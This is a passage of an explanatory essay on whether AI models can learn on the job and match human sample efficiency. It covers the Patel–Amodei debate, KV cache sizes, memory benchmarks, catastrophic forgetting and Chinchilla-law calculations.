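Patel's video editors learned on the job what he and the audience liked and which trade-offs he would accept. In the February 2026 interview, Patel told Amodei that a language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but that he had no ongoing way to help it improve. He thought this would keep him from handing over a whole job even if models could operate a computer perfectly.

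### Amodei's answer

Amodei expected a future model to learn the editor's job mostly by looking things up. It would go through the earlier interviews and the edit history, read what viewers had written online, and ask Patel and his staff questions. Much of what a person picks up in six months would then be in its context window.

Amodei drew his evidence from programming, where some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves. He said that customers of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their firm. Patel objected that a codebase is already a written record of the work. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since reading that record then replaces learning on the job.

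They agree about programming, so their dispute is about how much of the work in other jobs has been written down. An editing history shows what an editor cut, but often not why. Patel's reasons may exist only in conversations that nobody recorded, though a model with access to those conversations could keep a transcript.

Patel also questioned the evidence from programming. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers working on code they already knew felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the benefit inside Anthropic was unambiguous, and estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by 15–20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. The study tested older tools with developers who had little to learn about the code, so it doesn't show how well a newer model does the work of someone new to it.

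Amodei also thought a model's broad knowledge might make up for its lack of experience in a particular job. A trained model knows more than he does about baseball, electronics and the history of the samurai. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker, shorter-term version of the learning people do at work, though a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He expected broad training and in-context learning to do most of what on-the-job learning does for people, and to earn AI companies trillions of dollars, even if no model ever fully learned on the job. Asked when an AI would match a human editor with six months in the job, he guessed one to three years and gave that roughly even odds.

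### Patel's case for changing the weights

Patel replied in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay about learning on the job. He accepted that nobody would need to change the weights if six months of work fit into a context window and the model used all of it well. But he argued that relying on the context window was a poor way to learn.

One of his reasons is waste. He estimates that serving users takes 30–50% of an AI company's computing power and does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet only real use shows what organisations want from a model and which mistakes it tends to make in their work. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who reads ever more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

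Patel also thinks that learning requires compression. An experienced editor has turned her days at work into a few judgements that she can apply to an episode she has never seen, without remembering each day word for word. He points out that some people with near-perfect recall find abstractions and metaphors difficult. The comparison with human memory is only suggestive, since a model could store experience differently from a brain and still use it well. His argument about the cost of storage is easier to check.

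### Six months in a context window

For each token in the context, every layer of a transformer computes a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value is the information it passes on to them. The model keeps both in the KV cache so that it does not have to compute them again. The size of the cache is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

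where a head is one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer, and the 2 counts the key and the value. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay uses Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, as its example. It has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes, so each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. Suppose that a worker reads, hears and writes 30,000 tokens a day.

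| Experience | Tokens | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| About a month (33 days) | 1 million | 0.33 terabytes |
| Six months (125 working days) | 3.75 million | 1.2 terabytes |
| 500 days | 15 million | 4.9 terabytes |

The model's weights take up about 0.14 terabytes, so the cache for 500 days is 35 times as large as the model. Many users can share the weights, but each user needs a separate cache. An ordinary transformer reads the whole cache for every token it generates. If the memory delivers 5 terabytes a second, reading the cache would take about a second per token.

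Newer designs reduce storage and reading time in several ways. Llama 3 70B already shares each key-value head among eight query heads. Without this, the 500-day cache would be about 39 terabytes instead of 4.9. Other models compress the keys and values into a shorter list of numbers, or store each number in one byte or less. Some limit most layers to the last few thousand tokens and keep the full history in the rest. If only a quarter of the layers kept it, at one byte per number, the 4.9 terabytes would shrink to about 0.6. With sparse attention, the model selects a small number of relevant earlier tokens and reads only those, which saves reading time but not necessarily storage. Cache compaction replaces the stored keys and values with a smaller set that should have nearly the same effect.

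For a job done in text, these savings support Amodei's claim that long context is an engineering problem. Several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens by early 2026, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Six months of work at 30,000 tokens a day would need a window only two to four times as large. The video editor is a harder case. At Patel's estimate of a million tokens per hour of video, two hours of footage a day would come to 250 million tokens in six months, which would take up 82 terabytes of memory in the Llama design.

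A large context window also helps little if the model handles its contents badly. Patel told Amodei that people notice models getting worse as the context fills up, and Amodei thought that training on longer contexts could fix this. But training on six months of context requires examples that long, and Aschenbrenner noted that the internet has hardly any records of a person's thinking over even one month.

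### Notes and memory files

A cheaper method is to have the model write notes on what it learns and have the harness add them back to the context when they are relevant. Products such as Claude already remember facts about their users this way. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he imagines teaching the saxophone by having a student try it once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another student who has never played. The comparison works well for abilities that people cannot put into words, which may include an editor's sense of timing, but less well for office knowledge, much of which consists of facts and procedures. Unlike the second student, a language model reading its notes already has a great deal of knowledge about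 editing.

Most tests find that notes help, but not reliably. *SCLATE* (2026) tried ten combinations of harness and memory with ten models, and every form of memory beat having none. But adding a separate memory system to a harness's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) found that well-chosen lessons transferred reliably between model families, but no automatic method of producing lessons helped in every setting. Models can evidently use good notes, but writing them seems to be harder.

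A correct note can still lower an agent's performance when the agent applies it to the wrong problems. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studied agents over 12 rounds of program repair involving several families of bugs. The researchers kept the learned skills the same and varied only which problems the harness could retrieve them for. This difference alone determined whether a skill that helped with its own family of bugs raised or lowered overall performance. An editor's assistant could make the same mistake by applying a rule about long interviews to short clips.

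*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that notes can also get worse as a model revises them. It compared notes that a model wrote from all its experience at once with notes that it updated batch by batch. Only the second method is possible on the job, because a worker has to use early lessons before later experience is available.

### Measuring improvement with experience

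An agent that does well on its fortieth task may have learned from the first 39, or it may already have been good at such tasks. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) distinguished these explanations by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every task.

Their tasks contain hidden patterns that a model could not have learned in training. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices for electronics are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true. The other five sequences involve programming, radio signals, disease outbreaks,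 sales forecasts and poker.

The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that experience brings:

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

| Form of memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
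|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Whole history in the context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad that the model keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
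| ACE, a playbook updated after each task | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model keeps | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched it when both used the same model, at about the same cost. Most of the gains are uncertain by three to six points in either direction, and GPT-5.4's gain with the full history is uncertain by nine. The clearest result is that no system achieved much more than a quarter of the available improvement.

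Gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Code's gain was 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database. The top system learned almost nothing from the disease studies, where coincidental patterns seemed to mislead it. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and stick to it after feedback showed it was wrong.

The top system also gained little from experience in the programming sequence. Amodei could say he would expect this, because a model that can reread the code has less need to remember it. But Asawa and colleagues chose only tasks where experience should help, so the model may also have failed to reuse what it had found.

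Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained more encouraging results in *ContinualSkillBench*. They gave three models 100 tasks in each of five fields, ordered so that earlier tasks could help with later ones, and provided feedback after each task. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, models scored higher when they worked through the sequence than when they started afresh. GPT-5.3-Codex's score improved from 0.38 to 0.61 in healthcare, but only from 0.718 to 0.723 in office work.

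In three of the fields, they also compared keeping earlier tasks and feedback in the context with having the model maintain a library of written skills. Both methods averaged about 0.57 across the two models they tested. Written skills were better for repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while the full context was often better for open-ended work. GPT-4o, the oldest and weakest model in the study, wrote more skills than the others but reused them less. This fits the view that turning experience into general lessons is itself an ability that improves with the model.

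The order of the tasks can make a memory system look better than it is. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks deliberately reuse earlier solutions, evidence or methods, and compared them with sequences not arranged this way. The arranged sequences showed more clearly which memory designs could learn new things. In the unarranged sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent perform worse. An ordinary week at work probably falls between the two, with some tasks that build on each other and many that do not.

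The newest large test looks more like a job. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, has 120 sequences of five assignments, written by more than 50 professionals. In one sequence, an engineer lists the fixes that an old processor design needs in the first assignment, then uses the earlier findings to write a customer notice in the fifth. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, averaging about 27 items, before starting the next assignment. The best performer, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences when given feedback and a second attempt.

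These figures are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 86% of sequences and all five in 23%, but an agent that fails one assignment doesn't get to attempt the rest. Among sequences in which it had passed every earlier assignment, it passed the second in 66%, the third in 69%, the fourth in 85% and the fifth in 70%, so it did not get steadily worse as the work built up. The sequences that continued were probably the easier ones, though their later assignments also had longer checklists. The research team points out that measuring what the agents learned across sequences would require a matching run in which their memory is wiped before each sequence.

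All of these systems kept their weights fixed. Asawa and colleagues would accept systems that update their weights but have not yet tested any. The results therefore show how well systems could learn from context and notes by 2026, but not whether Patel's preferred method would do better.

### Why new lessons damage old ones

Training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because many pieces of knowledge share the same weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI memory, traces the finding to experiments that McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989.

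A model with two weights is enough to show how learning something new can damage what a model has already learned. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). It must now learn to give 3 for (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, w₂ has no effect on the error, and training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new example alone doesn't change w₂.

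IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the older remedies into three. In replay, the developer mixes old examples with new ones. In the small model above, this finds the solution that satisfies both, but someone has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Regularisation, as in DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation from 2017, makes it harder to change weights that matter for earlier tasks. In the example, holding back w₁ might leave it at 2, making both answers wrong by 1. The third remedy adds new weights for new skills.

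Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most popular way to add weights to a language model. The developer freezes a large table of weights and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. If the large table is 8,192 by 8,192, two thin tables of width 16 contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The thin tables, called an adapter, are small enough that a company could store a set for every customer. Transformer likens an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but could not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

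Continual training does work for narrower models. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on data from Bosch, where models predict which machines need attention. Over five years, 25 new product configurations arrived, and the company could not keep all the old sensor data. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. But such a model makes one well-defined prediction and receives a steady stream of data about it, whereas Patel's editor gets a few remarks a week on many different matters.

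The same difference limits the commercial systems that already learn from use. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay cites Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. It learns from over 400 million requests a day, all with the same goal, which suggestions people accept. As of June 2026, Patel had not seen a model learn different things for different users in this way, because one person's sessions provide too little data for current training methods. Continual learning therefore depends partly on how much a model can learn from each example.

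A network can also lose the ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. After a long series of tasks, some of its units may output zero whatever the input. Training adjusts a unit's weights according to how they affect the error. If a unit always outputs zero, its weights have no effect on the error, so training doesn't change them and the unit never recovers. As more units stop working this way, the network learns each new task more slowly. Freezing weights to protect old knowledge also reduces the network's ability to learn, because fewer weights can change.

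Continual backpropagation, which Sutton and his colleagues developed, keeps replacing such units during training. The algorithm finds the few units that contribute least, gives them new random input weights, and sets their output weights to zero at first so that the replacements do not disturb the rest of the network. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. Fresh units clearly help with loss of plasticity, but it is less clear how they would protect knowledge stored in units that the network keeps changing.

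Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns before it starts work will need constant correction. They want to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, but the algorithm alone is not enough evidence that they can.

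### Newer ways to update a model

Test-time training turns the context into training data. The model uses its prediction errors on the incoming text to adjust a small set of weights while it works, instead of storing keys and values for every token. Those weights take up the same space after ten million tokens as after ten thousand. But they hold only a summary of the context, so new material can push out old details, which is catastrophic forgetting on a smaller scale.

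In Google's Titans design, a small memory module changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, which Google presented in November 2025, extends the idea to parts that change at several speeds. Fast parts adapt to the current context, slower ones pick up stable patterns, and the deepest hardly change. According to IBM, a test model called Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and was more accurate on common-sense questions. Hope and Titans also did better than some rival designs at finding a particular fact in a long text.

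These are promising results for small models. Hope had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, whereas Transformer cites an estimate of a trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. The tests measured how well Hope remembered, and did not include learning a new skill in a real workplace. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, its lead author, also doubted that it would be enough.

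Sparse memory updates reduce interference by changing fewer weights. The model has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few for any one token. Training on a new fact changes only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. Most other knowledge is stored in slots that don't change. This method suits separate facts better than a skill such as editing, which probably draws on many slots that other abilities also need.

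Patel is most hopeful about on-policy self-distillation, which moves what a model has learned in its context into its weights. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has a long work session in its context, and the student does not. The student attempts a new task, and at each token the teacher computes which tokens it would have preferred. Training then reduces the total difference between them:

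loss = Σ difference(student's probabilities without the session, teacher's probabilities with it)

with one term for each token the student wrote. Suppose Patel has explained during the session that he wants each episode to open with the guest's boldest claim. The teacher might give such an opening a probability of 80%, and the student 5%. Training raises the student's figure until it prefers that opening without having seen the conversation.

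The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives two advantages of this method over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: nobody has to write a program that checks the result, and the student model gets a signal at every token instead of a single reward at the end. Patel also expects the method to disturb the model's other knowledge less than training it to reproduce the whole session would, since the model keeps the lesson without memorizing most of the words.

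But the student can only learn what the teacher learned in context. If the teacher has picked up a wrong belief and does not correct it, as happened with many systems in Continual Learning Bench, self-distillation will make that belief permanent. The teacher's feedback also becomes less useful once the student has made a mistake, because the teacher is then judging text it would never have written. Patel mentions a possible fix, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards.

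His more speculative proposal is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and trains in it. He takes the idea from EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had two hours to practise. For every real move, it simulates dozens more. A podcast audience is far harder to simulate than an Atari game, because the simulation would have to reflect what listeners like, which is part of what the model has yet to learn.

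### The forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, Transformer reports. Amodei had already said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. By February 2026, he said there was a good chance it would be solved within another year or two.

The published tests up to autumn 2026 do not support Douglas's view. In June the best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible gain from experience, and in October the strongest agents still had fixed weights and failed most of their assignments. A defender could say that "satisfying" sets no clear standard, and could point out that agents with notes and long contexts now improve at many tasks. But they don't improve reliably enough for Patel to treat one as he treats a new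 editor. An AI company may also have made progress that it hasn't published.

Karpathy, quoted in Transformer, expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models and thinks learning on the job is three to five big papers away. Liu thinks a system would have to collect training data from its own experience, work out what problem it faces, and add new knowledge without losing the old. Current methods rely on people to prepare the data. Others think the question matters less. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and Mowshowitz argues that models would transform the world even without it.

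Developers would also have reasons to keep weights fixed even if they could prevent forgetting. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that customers trust a model partly because it behaves the same from day to day, and one that learned from each user might behave differently for each. Malicious users could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release may not remain valid if a model keeps learning afterward. A company that wanted its model to learn like Patel's editor would have to decide whose corrections to accept and keep testing the model for as long as it was in use.

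## Learning from little data

Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. An editor working for Patel gets only a few comments a week, so a model in that job would have to learn a lot from each one. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argued, partly from a calculation that anyone can check, that models are so far behind people in sample efficiency that making them larger cannot close the gap.

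### A childhood and a training run

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day over 18 years. That comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". But 10 to 100 trillion tokens is 50,000 to 500,000 times his total for a childhood, and a million-fold difference would take 200 trillion. In a June 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, the largest figure for an open model is 40 trillion tokens, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which is 200,000 times Patel's total.

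So he probably overstates the ratio, but not by enough to affect his argument. His count of words may also be too high, since *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives about 100 million words by the age of 13.

Models also need far more data than people to learn a single skill. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years as preparation. Adding a skill to a model after pretraining also takes a lot of data. AI companies hire specialists to write examples and grading guides for skills as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files, and Patel says each skill takes hundreds of specialists. A student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model in reinforcement learning attempts each problem hundreds or thousands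 of times.

### Why a larger model would not be enough

Larger models generally need less data to reach the same loss (average error in predicting new text). The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or connections between cells, while Patel estimates that the largest models have roughly 5 trillion weights. If one synapse is equivalent to about one weight, a model with 100 trillion weights might learn as efficiently as a person.

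Patel tests this idea with the Chinchilla law from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the loss from too few weights, and the third is the loss from too little data.

Training takes about 6ND calculations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to trade weights against data. At the best split, a slightly larger model with slightly less data would have the same loss, which means that

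αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The weights term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit, so that the weights term disappears. The data term can then rise to the old total without making the loss any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that this requires,

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10. An infinitely large model would still need more than a tenth of the data, and a gap of 50,000 would shrink only to about 6,000.

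The constants A, B and E have dropped out, so the result depends only on the two exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the exponents from data in a published chart and got different values. One of the original researchers later explained that the first fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to a different collection of web text.

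| Fit | α | β | Largest possible saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Chinchilla, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| The same, with five unusual runs included | 0.345 | 0.452 | 6.4 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |

A model the size of a brain would save less data than an infinitely large one. The LessWrong essay uses 150 trillion synapses for the brain and a rumoured 10 trillion weights for Claude Mythos, which makes the brain 15 times as large. If Mythos's training compute was split optimally between model size and data, the refitted law implies that a model 15 times its size would need about a quarter of the data to perform as well.

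The saving is greater for a model that did not start from the best split between weights and data. Developers often train small models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard recommendation at 20 tokens per weight and the practice for such models at about 2,000. At 2,000, most of the avoidable loss comes from having too few weights, and the refitted law gives a maximum saving of a factor of about 160. That would still leave a gap of several hundredfold.

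### What the calculation assumes

The law has to hold far outside the range in which researchers measured it. The Chinchilla models had between 70 million and 16 billion weights and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A model with a brain's 100 trillion weights and a childhood's 200 million tokens would have one token for every 500,000 weights. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, five runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight. These runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar amounts of computation, and the law fitted them badly, so the researchers left them out of their main estimate.

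Other work also gives reasons for caution. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the law's advice on how to split computation, which was the law's purpose. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law predicted loss less accurately the further it was extrapolated beyond the computation used to fit it. Patel's argument depends on treating weights and data as separate terms, which *Skaling* (2026) questions. In one comparison, a formula in which the two interact had about a third of the error when predicting larger models, but it was hardly better at the most distant predictions.

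The calculation also assumes that developers keep training models in the same way. With standard training, it probably overstates the benefit of a larger model. Kim and colleagues held the data at 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's total for a childhood, and found that a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model had overfitted, meaning it learned accidental details of its training text that did not help with new text. But a better training method might reduce the data needed by more than the law predicts. The table supports Patel's claim that different constants would not change the nature of his result, but a different method could change more than the constants.

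Loss is also a poor measure for comparing models with people. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems better than people at predicting the next token, yet does much worse on most tasks. If people never reach a large model's loss, nobody can say how many tokens a person would need to match it. The calculation shows how far size alone can reduce a model's need for data, but not where people would fall on the same curve.

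Even with these limits, this is better evidence of a fundamental barrier than a list of current failures would be. If the law is roughly right, or too generous, no feasible increase in model size would let current pretraining work with as little text as a child gets.

### Knowledge that people bring to a new task

According to the LessWrong essay, most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who starts driving already understands moving objects and other people's intentions. A network with random weights has to learn all of this from driving data.

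As evidence, the essay describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues hid the cues that players usually rely on in a simple video game. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, disguised the surfaces that players could use, and turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled in an unfamiliar direction. When they hid the main object cues together, players' finishing time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to memorising moves. Hiding the meaning and use of objects hardly affected a reinforcement learning program on a smaller version of the game, because the program had never relied on those cues.

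*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) took the opposite approach, giving a program built-in ideas of objects, physics, agents and goals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion says the program then learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people. Because the program was not a deep neural network, this is evidence that prior knowledge helps, but not that a network could acquire such knowledge efficiently.

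Prior knowledge explains why people can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice much better than it explains why they can learn from only 200 million words. Patel's word total covers a whole childhood, so it already includes any language that gave a person prior knowledge. Prior knowledge can therefore explain the larger gap, the one in words, only if it came from something other than language.

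The essay also argues that an educated adult should be compared with a trained model learning within a session. Such a model can often pick up a new notation from one example or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. The essay predicts that models will need fewer examples of a new pattern as their internal representations improve. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 supports this prediction, unless the model had practised on many similar games.

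Patel replies that a trained model still needs enormous amounts of data for each new skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. Both sides have a point. Models quickly learn rules and conventions that fit into a prompt, but companies probably wouldn't pay hundreds of experts per skill if a manual and a few examples worked as well. Some of that money goes toward making models reliable, and people also need practice to become reliable.

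### Sight, genes and imagined practice

Children learn from what they see and touch as well as from words. In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much visual data as there was text in a large training set. The LessWrong essay corrects his figures, using about 10 bits a second for each of a million optic nerve fibres, and adding only 20% for the second eye because the two eyes see mostly the same things. Over 200 million waking seconds, up to the age of 12, that gives

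1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

Forty trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits at 4 bits per token, so the child has received about 15 times as much information through the eyes alone.

Gwern Branwen calls such totals meaningless because most of what people see is repetitive and predictable. Someone who looks at a screen for an hour receives many bits but learns little from most of them. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Models would still use roughly a thousand times as much data as a person.

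People born blind are a better test than any of these conversions. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, estimates in the discussion under the essay that over 99% of sensory data is visual. Yet people born blind, and those who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent and competent as others except where the missing sense matters directly. This is strong evidence that the amount of visual data does not explain human learning, though touch and movement still provide experience that a text model lacks. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read get far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This part of his argument is weaker, because he gives no figure and signing is a full language.

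In response to the suggestion that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or about 0.75 gigabytes of data (Patel says 3 gigabytes), whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Genes therefore cannot store the brain's learned connections, but they could specify a good way of learning, along with drives such as curiosity.

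The essay cites Agent57 to show how useful such a drive can be. This game-playing program, which has a built-in reward for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari test, including some where earlier programs had hardly ever found a reward. Patel accepts that evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning. If it did, current models may be missing something important, even if it takes up little space.

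People may also get more from each experience by going over it in their minds. EfficientZero V2, a newer version of the game-playing program that inspired Patel's "dreaming" proposal, learns to predict how a game will develop and uses those predictions to plan. After two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. On Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for people.

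Byrnes doubts that imagined practice explains the human advantage. If a program needs 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones, he considers the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person replaying a memory also pays less attention to new input, so the replay displaces some real experience. Imagined practice is useful when real data are scarce, but it does not show that the program learns as people do.

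### An equal-data challenge

Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair, since the teenager also has years of other experience. He therefore proposes a test, open to any general learning algorithm, in which the algorithm first spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours of driving with little instruction. He says no existing algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person, and that if one could, companies would already be using it because it would be far easier than their current methods.

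The essay's author replies that the size of the car's computer is a large part of the problem. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each, which is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience and some ordinary improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person. Nobody has done this experiment, so the estimate is a guess, and the author agrees that some algorithms for learning reusable models of the world are still missing.

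The challenge is harder to dismiss than Patel's ratio because the machine gets years of experience. Even so, a program might fail it either because it learns badly or because nobody can afford to train a large enough one. Byrnes accepts that brain size could in principle explain both why people learn efficiently and why AI has not caught up, but he thinks brains differ too much from giant language models for that explanation to be right.

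### Experiments with limited data

Researchers have begun to train models on amounts of data closer to what a child gets. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, equal to about three months of waking life. Their model is given one full frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like and the small pieces of the later one show how they have moved, so the model has to learn about motion to fill in the gaps.

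The researchers can then use these predictions to find an object without training the model on labelled examples. They shift a small patch of the picture and see which other parts the model predicts will move with it. On tests of motion, depth and finding objects, the model came close to systems trained with human labels and sometimes matched them. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks.

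This result shows that the training method can matter a lot when data are limited. On a test of simple physics, such as what happens when a hand moves a supporting object, the new model scored close to 100% in most categories. V-JEPA2, an existing video model, also scored that high after its usual training, but not after training on the children's videos. The new model has a standard transformer design and was trained in the ordinary way, by gradually adjusting its weights, so it did not need a radically new kind of network. But the physics test covers only very short events, and Aw and colleagues compared the model with other AI systems, not with children.

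Language models have done less well with children's data. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts of conversations from 20 English-speaking families. GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 55% of the time on average when trained on one family's transcripts, and 67% when trained on all of them. On a test of basic world knowledge, it stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The results show that grammar needs less text than world knowledge does. They do not show how a model would do with a child's full experience, because the transcripts contained only 2.8 million tokens, far fewer than a child hears, and the models could not see what the families were talking about.

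The annual BabyLM competition allows more text, with limits of 10 million and 100 million words for its standard contests (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much computation as they like. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller contest learned by filling in hidden words, with the choice of hidden words changing during training. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that models trained at this scale learned language better with a memory that fades, as a person's does.

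Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could train a model on 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. They stopped larger models from overfitting by using up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because each may pick up different patterns in the same text. Five models with 1.4 billion weights each did as well together as standard training would with 3.75 times as much data. The researchers extrapolated to unlimited numbers and sizes of models, and estimated that these methods could at most match standard training with 5.17 times as much data.

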